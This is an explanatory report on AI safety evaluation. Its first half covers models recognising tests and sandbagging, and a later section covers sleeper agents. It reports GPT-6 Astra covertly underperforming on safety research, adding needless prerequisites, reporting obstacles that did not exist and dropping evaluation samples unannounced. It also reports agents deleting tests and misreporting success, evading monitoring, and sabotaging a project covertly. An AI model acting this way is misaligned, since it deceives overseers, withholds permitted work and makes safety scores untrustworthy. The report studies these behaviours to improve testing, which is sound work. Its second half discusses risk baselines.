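The easiest way to measure awareness is to read a model's written reasoning and count the runs in which it mentions a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this for a stage of OpenAI's o3 training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment scenarios. On ordinary capability tests, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming also rose more broadly, and longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because it occurred even in a scenario where the length of the reasoning barely changed.

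In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that models from several companies scored highly at recognising a safety test. It used a test from Anthropic in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, and that Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80 percent. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both articles suggest that the models adjust their behaviour to pass, but these scores measure only recognition. The test is also well known, so a model may have read about the scenario in its training data and might not recognise a new one so easily.

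Evaluators who read a model's written reasoning will miss any recognition of the test that the model doesn't write down. In one of the o3 scenarios, which pressures an agent to falsify its records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs between the end of the problem-solving stage and the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned better reasons for behaving well or learned to leave the metagaming out of its written reasoning. The model had also started to use odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, and finding them took a lot of reading by hand. Newer models have more control over what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra altered reasoning of about a thousand tokens as instructed in 60.9 percent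 of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models also sometimes suspect a test when there is none. In samples of real traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT replies. A later OpenAI study, limited to real coding tasks where the agent met a warning, found stated suspicion in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of them, depending on the model. The methods and models differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the kind of task strongly affects how often models suspect a test. A fair comparison therefore needs real tasks that resemble the test.

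Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use can reveal recognition that it would not have mentioned. But the question itself suggests the possibility of a test, so a correct answer does not show that the model would have thought of it unprompted. The answer may also be false, as in Schoen and Nitishinskaya's example of a model that was asked whether a question was part of its developers' oversight.

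Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it is aware of being tested. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes can already separate test prompts from real ones in leading open-weight models. However, a probe may pick up a difference in writing style that the model does not use.

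Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 tries to address this problem. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema notes, these figures still don't show whether the choices became better or worse.

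### How much recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments change a model's awareness that it is being tested and observe the effect on its behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of a method for reducing covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The method trains models to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

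But the training also made the models mention tests more often. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore exist only in tests, and the published rates don't show how much.

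*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become stronger during alignment training, including one that represents fake or suspicious content. Suppressing that feature made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested had lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour, but it is not conclusive, because suppressing features that alignment training had strengthened could also undo some of that training.

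In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small experiment published on LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. This line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent, but for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's other test environments, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark that was not designed as a trap. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

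Other results suggest that awareness of being tested often matters little. In one of the o3 scenarios, reasoning about oversight increased greatly during training, while the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the chance to secretly sabotage a research project it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. But with so few runs, the true effect of suspicion could be anything from about 30 percentage points less sabotage to 45 points more.

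*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) offers the best explanation so far, and is the study behind OpenAI's finding that its test overstated how often models ignore warnings. All six models did worse in the test than in similar real coding tasks, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, the models stated that they were in a test. This awareness made them behave worse, whereas most people fear that it makes models behave better in tests than in real use.

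Success depended on the purpose that the model attributed to the test. When the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, 61.3 percent of runs succeeded. When it guessed that the test was about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, only 22.8 percent did. Presumably, a model that expects malicious instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

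Hsu and Arnesen then tested the explanation experimentally. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose of the test moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and real tasks were only roughly matched, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the finding could also explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured.

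These findings don't justify a general correction to safety scores, because the direction of the error differs between tests and between models. The trend across model generations is a stronger reason for concern. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so the next generation may recognise a test that the current one takes as real. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests. If awareness improves behaviour on those tests, GPT-6.2 Astra could behave worse than GPT-6 Astra in real use despite similar scores.

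### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging has appeared in controlled tests. In one o3 scenario, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will stop its developer from releasing it. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of runs, up from 1.7 percent before its alignment training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran a version of the scenario in which a low score blocked release. During the problem-solving stage, reasoning about the test increased significantly only in the version that rewarded underperformance. The model's attention to the test therefore depended on the consequences of its score, so a low rate of awareness on tests without consequences is weak evidence of a low rate on tests that decide a release.

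In its 2026 Risk Report, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests, and understand how people monitor them, better than researchers currently believe. A model could underperform on a dangerous-capability test because a person told it to, or on its own initiative to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Anthropic also accepts that its measures of this awareness are imperfect.

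The most detailed recent evidence of hidden underperformance concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first noticed the behaviour in everyday work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of the company's November 2026 report, staff had complained that the model added needless prerequisites to safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project to evaluate sabotage by models, then advanced quickly after switching models.

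OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks to check the complaints. The two tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but their variable names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as capabilities research. OpenAI measured completion with a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items under the safety label and 16 percent under the capabilities label, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The researchers then removed successive groups of runs to see what might explain the gap.

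| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning stated a decision to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that looked only for a stated decision to withhold help would have missed nearly all of the hidden shortfall. The last row suggests that ethical doubt is involved but doesn't prove that it caused the shortfall, because the safety label may have produced both.

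OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence its release or strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, which fits the finding that an extra instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes a much more pessimistic interpretation from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares sees the surprise as a sign that developers do not know what is going on inside their models and should back off.

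The effect on the score matters more to a tester than the motive. If Astra treated a dangerous-capability test as it treated safety research, it would complete 10 steps when it could have completed 16, and the transcript might contain no sign of the shortfall. The problem could also affect tests of other models. In one case, Astra dropped some samples from a safety evaluation it was working on without clearly telling the user. Matched pairs are a useful check for both problems, since a model that does much better on the harmless-looking version probably did not try its best on the other.

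### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in Petri, a free tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the users and operates the simulated tools while the model being tested responds. Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of cue that can make a model suspect a test. Some are flaws in the simulation that testers can remove, such as an implausible user or a tool whose replies contradict each other. Others, such as unusual authority or access to secret information, are often what the scenario is meant to test, so removing them would defeat its purpose.

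Anthropic rewrote the scenarios with more concrete background and fewer hints that nobody was watching. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model receives it and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten. Anthropic then ran Petri on ten models with two auditors. Three models, including one of the auditors, judged the transcripts. On Claude models, the new scenarios alone cut awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent.

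Misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. This could mean that awareness had little effect on their behaviour, or that the models still recognised the tests but mentioned them less often. Anthropic relied on what the models said and has no firm evidence about unspoken awareness. Several models did take drastic action that nobody had asked for less often. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the temptations now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed them. A more realistic scenario may therefore need more runs before it produces the situation it was built to test.

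Real conversations are a better starting point than invented ones. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes a method that has a new model continue anonymised conversations from a recent product. For agents, a language model also has to simulate the tools, and any inconsistency in its replies can reveal the simulation. In *Predicting LLM safety before release*, a discussion of the method, one participant says that tool errors also make models suspect a test in real use. The participant adds that suspicion is lower in the replayed conversations when the method doesn't simulate tools.

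Improvement on a realistic test is also more likely to carry over to real use. After an unreleased model caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company built tests from them and found that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. Outsiders usually can't build such tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, privacy prevents developers from sharing real conversations with them.

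Testers can also measure misbehaviour directly in real data, some of which is public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from Transluce's own work. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Such a study avoids most of the problem of artificial surroundings, but it is unsuitable for harms that must not happen even once.

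### Varying the test and reporting the worst result

Security researchers faced a similar problem long before language models. They run suspicious programs on isolated machines to observe their behaviour, but some malicious programs check for signs of such a machine and behave harmlessly when they find them. Aonzo and colleagues draw on this experience without claiming that AI agents are malicious. Their argument requires only that an agent able to observe its surroundings can respond to them.

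They recommend running the same task in several versions that differ in their tools, software, logging and response times, and then reporting the worst result. If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of runs in one version and 15 percent in another, the average hides how much the set-up affects its behaviour. They also suggest connecting the agent to realistic systems that block irreversible actions, treating it as a warning sign if the agent repeatedly checks the test environment, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release.

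The worst of several results is partly due to chance, as is the best result from several attacks. If an agent's true failure rate is 5 percent in each of ten versions of a test, and the tester runs each version 100 times, the highest observed rate will average between 8 and 9 percent. The tester should therefore repeat the worst version with fresh runs before reporting its rate. A more basic problem is that the model may recognise every version as a test. All of them may then give the same misleading result, and their agreement will make it look reliable.

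### Planting a fault to test the test

Testers can find out how often a test misses a badly behaved model by creating such a model themselves. Aonzo and colleagues describe 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives a particular year. The hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. Although the behaviour was artificial, the research showed that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a serious fault.

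OpenAI and Apollo Research gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a future system, then trained it not to take covert actions. According to The Decoder, the training suppressed the goal but did not fully erase it, and adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. Without such prompts, evaluators could have concluded that the training had removed the goal.

A broader trial would cover the whole testing procedure. One team would plant faults in some copies of a model and leave others clean, and a second team would test all the copies without knowing which were faulty. The results would show the procedure's detection rate and false-alarm rate, as they would for a grader. If the second team caught 18 of 20 faulty copies, the detection rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 97 percent.

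The main weakness of such trials is that researchers can only plant faults they can think of and know how to produce. A fault that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find, especially if the model had also become better at recognising tests. A poor detection rate on planted faults is therefore strong evidence against a procedure, but a good rate is only moderate evidence in its favour.

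### How much a clean result is worth

A detection rate makes it possible to work out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. If p is the probability that a model is misaligned before the test, d is the share of misaligned models that the test catches, and the test never flags a well-behaved model, then

probability of misalignment after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

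Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5 percent and that the test catches 90 percent of misaligned models that don't recognise it and 10 percent of those that do. The value of a clean result then depends on what proportion of misaligned models would recognise the test.

| Misaligned models that recognise the test | Misaligned models caught | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
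| None | 90% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 70% | 1.6% |
| 75% | 30% | 3.6% |
| All | 10% | 4.5% |

A clean test result makes misalignment about ten times less likely if no misaligned models recognise the test, but lowers its probability by less than a third if three-quarters of them do.

False alarms matter too, as Hsu and Arnesen's test showed when some models ignored genuine warnings. If the test catches 90 percent of misaligned models but also flags 20 percent of well-behaved ones, a clean result still lowers the probability of misalignment to about 0.7 percent. But a model that fails has only a 19 percent chance of being misaligned, so a developer would need to investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

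Repeating a test helps much less than it seems to, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If ten tests each caught 30 percent of misaligned models independently, ten clean results would lower the probability that a model is misaligned from 5 percent to about 0.15 percent. But if three-quarters of misaligned models recognise all ten tests, and each test catches only 10 percent of those, the probability after ten clean results is still about 1.4 percent. In that case, the probability after one clean result is 3.6 percent. A clean result on a second, different test that caught 90 percent of misaligned models, including those that had recognised the first, would lower it to 0.4 percent, which is more than nine further repeats of the first test would achieve.

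## Choosing the baseline a risk is measured against

Even an accurate test result means little without a comparison. Capability testers usually compare a new model with the one before it, which suits their purpose because a customer who upgrades cares mainly about the difference between the two.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor can mislead in a safety test. Suppose the old model answers 10 percent of dangerous requests, and 1 percent of those answers would really help someone cause harm. The new model answers only 5 percent, but 10 percent of its answers would really help. The developer can truthfully say that the new model answers dangerous requests half as often, yet it gives useful help with 0.5 percent of them instead of 0.1 percent. Even if the new model is safer, the old one may have been far too dangerous to serve as a standard.

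### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is the difference between that amount and a baseline:

marginal risk = R(new) − R(baseline)

where R is the probability or expected amount of harm. A negative result means that the new system reduces the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the difference as an amount and not as a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

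The choice of baseline can determine whether a system appears to increase or reduce risk. Suppose a health service wants to replace its telephone advice line with a chatbot, and the chatbot's bad advice seriously harms 21 of every 100,000 users (an invented figure).

| Compared with | Harmed per 100,000 | Marginal risk of the chatbot | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI (people search the web) | 30 | −9 | Whether AI has made people safer overall |
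| The best AI already available | 15 | +6 | Whether this chatbot adds anything worth having |
| The developer's previous chatbot | 24 | −3 | Whether to install the update |
| A competitor's chatbot | 40 | −19 | Which of the two to buy |
| The average of a reference group | 28 | −7 | Whether the product meets normal standards |
| The nurses who answer the phones now | 12 | +9 | Whether to replace the nurses |
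| A fixed limit | 10 | +11 | Whether to allow the chatbot at all |

The developer could truthfully advertise that its chatbot is safer than searching the web, its previous version, its competitor and the average product. But the health service would still harm nine more people in every 100,000 by switching to it.

### With and without modern AI

For misuse, the most important choice is whether the baseline includes other AI models. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

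Suppose a group has a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack without AI, 4 percent with the best model it can already get, and 4.2 percent with a new model. The new model adds 3.2 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline and 0.2 over the post-AI baseline. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs the larger figure, while someone deciding whether blocking this release would reduce the risk needs the smaller one. The easiest way to abuse these figures is to publish the smaller one without naming the baseline.

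Testers can measure a post-AI baseline by running other models, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. A pre-AI baseline takes more work to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers estimate every factor in the scenario twice, first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help, then assuming that all attackers make full use of it. Pre-AI baselines will get harder to estimate because recent attacks increasingly involve AI, so data on them doesn't reflect what would have happened without it.

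Some risks have no pre-AI baseline. An AI system can't escape its developer's control in a world without AI systems, so all of that risk is marginal risk.

One of Anthropic's danger thresholds uses a baseline that excludes recent AI models. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. The threshold therefore doesn't rise when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

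The company chose a different baseline for another threshold in the same policy, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to run at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown that had other causes. Progress might then be much faster than it would be without AI, but no faster than in the past, and Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect acceleration, but AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting this part of it.

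### How small increases add up

A post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model, and so does a baseline set by the developer's previous model. Suppose a policy allows any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk of the last one, and each of ten releases adds 5 percent. After the tenth, the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, or 63 percent higher, although every release passed with room to spare. Measured from the starting point, the second release would already have broken the limit, at 10.25 percent.

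A developer can also divide a large step into smaller ones. An upgrade that adds 20 percent would fail the test, but four successive upgrades of 4.7 percent each would pass and produce about the same total increase. If five companies each release two models a year and always measure against the most dangerous model on the market, they can together take ten steps in a single year, with each company responsible for only two.

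Ordinary tests would probably not detect the individual increases. If the first model fails on 2 percent of prompts and the next on 2.1 percent, a tester needs about 315,000 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About 2,500 prompts each would give the same chance of detecting the difference between the first model and the tenth release after it, which fails on about 3.3 percent. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one may therefore truthfully report ten times in a row that it found no increase.

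*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. It particularly criticises developers who justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one. The 5 percent in the example is an assumption, and the total can also fall if better safeguards make a release less dangerous than its predecessor.

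European transport regulators use a relative standard that doesn't drift in this way. The principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast the stable baselines of mature industries with AI, where developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. They warn that total risk can rise unnoticed while each company has a false sense of safety. GAMAB also allows no increase in risk, so small increases can't accumulate. But it still compares one system with another, and ten equally safe systems can do ten times as much harm as one if ten times as many people use them.

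### Grading against a reference group

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares products with a reference system based on openly available models of modest size. Version 1.0 sends a chatbot a large set of hazardous prompts and counts the responses that violate the benchmark's rules. Most of the grades depend on how that count compares with the reference system's.

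| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all responses |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

A grade measured against a reference system is more useful to a buyer than a bare percentage, which means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the prompts are. If MLCommons makes the prompts harder, the reference system will probably fail more often too, so the grades should stay roughly comparable.

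But a product's grade can change even if the product stays the same. Suppose a chatbot violates the rules in 2.5 percent of its responses. It is "good" if the reference system's rate is 2 percent, but only "fair" if that rate is 1 percent, and "very good" if it is 6 percent. Whoever chooses the reference group can therefore raise grades by including weak systems, except for the top grade, which uses a fixed limit. A buyer who wants to know how much harm to expect needs the percentages for both the product and the reference system, as well as the grade.

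### Replacing a human process

An organisation that wants AI to take over a job needs to know how well people do it now, and often nobody has checked. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare AI with people when the right answers are unavailable. Sometimes nobody can know the right answer, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released on bail. It may also arrive years late, cost too much to establish, or be information the organisation prefers not to collect.

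MARIA compares the old and new systems on up to three dimensions. Predictability is whether a system gives similar outputs when it repeats a task or receives the same material in different words. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. Interaction dominance is how well each system does against the other in games with simple scoring rules, such as trying to change the other's stated belief. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator reports that the systems can't be ranked and says which further tests might resolve the conflict.

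The researchers tried the predictability and capability parts of their method on an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5. The proposal was to replace one of them with a language model. They had each application scored ten times and found both human and AI reviewers consistent, but at systematically different levels. The AI agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and there were signs that it might favour large vendors. Using the AI also made the process faster and exposed it to new attacks, such as instructions hidden in an application. The paper gives no figures for these findings, so the example illustrates the method without showing how well it works.

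The method is good at finding where two systems differ, which helps an organisation decide where to use its limited expert time, but it is weaker as a measure of risk. A reviewer who gave every application a 4 would be perfectly predictable, but the scores would be useless for judging applications. Agreement with human reviewers is also a poor guide if those reviewers are biased. The case study also assumes that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm the safeguards. An organisation that badly wants to automate could make both assumptions without testing them. Before relying on the comparison, an organisation should have experts check a sample of the existing decisions, especially those where a mistake would be serious.

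### Fixed limits

A fixed limit doesn't depend on anyone else's behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For AI, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the results and set its limit just above them.

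AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are easier to test but less informative about harm. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets defend themselves. Estimating the harm directly requires both, and the estimates are very uncertain for rare catastrophes.

Total risk can also grow even when each model stays within its own limit. If the risks add up, ten models that each carry 90 percent of the permitted risk together carry nine times the permitted amount. A limit meant to protect the public therefore has to cover all the models in use, and no single developer can enforce such a limit.

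### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Several companies reserve the right to take their competitors' behaviour into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examined the thirteen safety frameworks that AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to other companies' models.

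| Framework | What the company compares with | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer that releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | It may adjust its security level |
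| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | A model is "critical" only if the attack could not happen without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | It considers the uplift beyond those tools |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | It looks for uplift beyond those tools |

OpenAI attaches the most detailed conditions to any adjustment. It says it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

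A broader change to Anthropic's policy has since replaced the clause in the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the company has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

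The old policy treated a careless competitor as a reason for an exception, while the new policy's strictest promises apply only when no competitor is close or when all of them are careful. But the new policy also adds disclosure duties. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

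All these clauses require a company to know a lot about its competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to measure their own models' abilities, may keep some safeguards secret and have a commercial reason to underrate their competitors' safeguards. They also question whether the total risk stays the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. It would do so only if attackers knew about the weaker model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using the two together.

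Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one serious attempt to misuse a model. One developer's weakly protected model stops 60 percent of the attempts made on it, and a second developer's well-protected model stops 95 percent. If every attacker already uses the weakly protected model, 400 succeed whatever the second developer does. But if 300 of them use the well-protected model out of habit and give up when it refuses, 280 succeed on the weakly protected model and 15 on the well-protected one, for a total of 295. If the second developer then lowers its protection to 65 percent, its safeguards are still stronger than its competitor's, but the total rises to 385, or 31 percent more.

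The argument fits accidents even less well, because bad health advice from one company's model doesn't reduce the harm from another's. The same applies to loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent.

### How well the case for marginal risk holds up

Supporters of marginal risk argue that it isolates what a decision changes. A developer can't remove the risk from models that other people have already released, and Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument is good when other companies would act the same way regardless. If an equally capable open-weight model with no safeguards is already on thousands of computers, withholding a similar one does little to reduce risk.

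This argument is much weaker when companies react to each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. If two companies both made OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than competitors, they could not keep lowering each other's safeguards indefinitely. However, a third company with very weak safeguards would give both a reason to move towards its level, and only their judgment about overall risk would hold them back.

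Measuring marginal risk can also leave no one responsible for a harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, so the marginal harm from each is zero, although together they caused it. Courts in some countries would hold all five liable. Meta's definition of a critical model has the same gap if read literally. If two models could each make the same attack possible, removing one would not prevent it, so neither would count as critical.

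The claim that marginal risk is easier to measure can hold when the grader is imperfect. The grader in the earlier example made both models' failure rates look far too high, but it measured a gap of 0.09 percentage points between them, close to the true gap of 0.1, because the false alarms almost cancelled out. They cancel only if the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models. The advantage also disappears if the tester can't examine the baseline properly, as is usually true of a competitor's private safeguards.

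Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for choosing between actions when the alternatives are known and won't change in response to the choice. It can't establish that the total risk is acceptable, and a company that relies on it to justify a dangerous release is assuming that the total is acceptable. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

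### Reporting two baselines

One remedy is to publish two comparisons, one against a fixed starting point and one against what is available now. Alaga and Chen ask developers to at least say which baseline they use, and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. MARIA calls for results against each declared baseline. Anthropic's policy requires the company to analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat in its regular Risk Reports, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is relatively small.

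In the drift example, the report on the tenth release would then give an increase of 5 percent over the last model and 63 percent over the first, so readers could see how large the total increase was. But reporting both figures would not have stopped any of the ten releases. For that, the developer also needs a limit on the increase over the fixed baseline. With a limit of 25 percent, the fifth release would be the first to fail, at 27.6 percent.

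A limit of this kind can seem unfair, because a company that adds almost nothing to the risk may have to stop while the competitors that caused most of the increase carry on. This is a reason for a regulator to apply the limit to every developer. Until one does, a company can still use the total increase to decide how strong its safeguards should be. The marginal figure remains useful for finding the releases and safeguards that make the most difference.

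The fixed baseline also needs to be remeasured over time. If testers have become better at drawing out models' capabilities since they measured the baseline, part of the apparent 63 percent may come from better testing. Developers should therefore keep the original model and rerun it with current methods. They should also repeat the comparison with people who have no AI whenever the tasks change.

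## Comparing people with and without the model

Developers often compare a model's test score with that of human experts. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score measures what the model can do by itself, but not what an untrained person could do with its help. To measure that, researchers run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

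### Expert scores and uplift

A model can beat experts and still provide little uplift. Carrying out an experiment takes manual skill as well as knowledge, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

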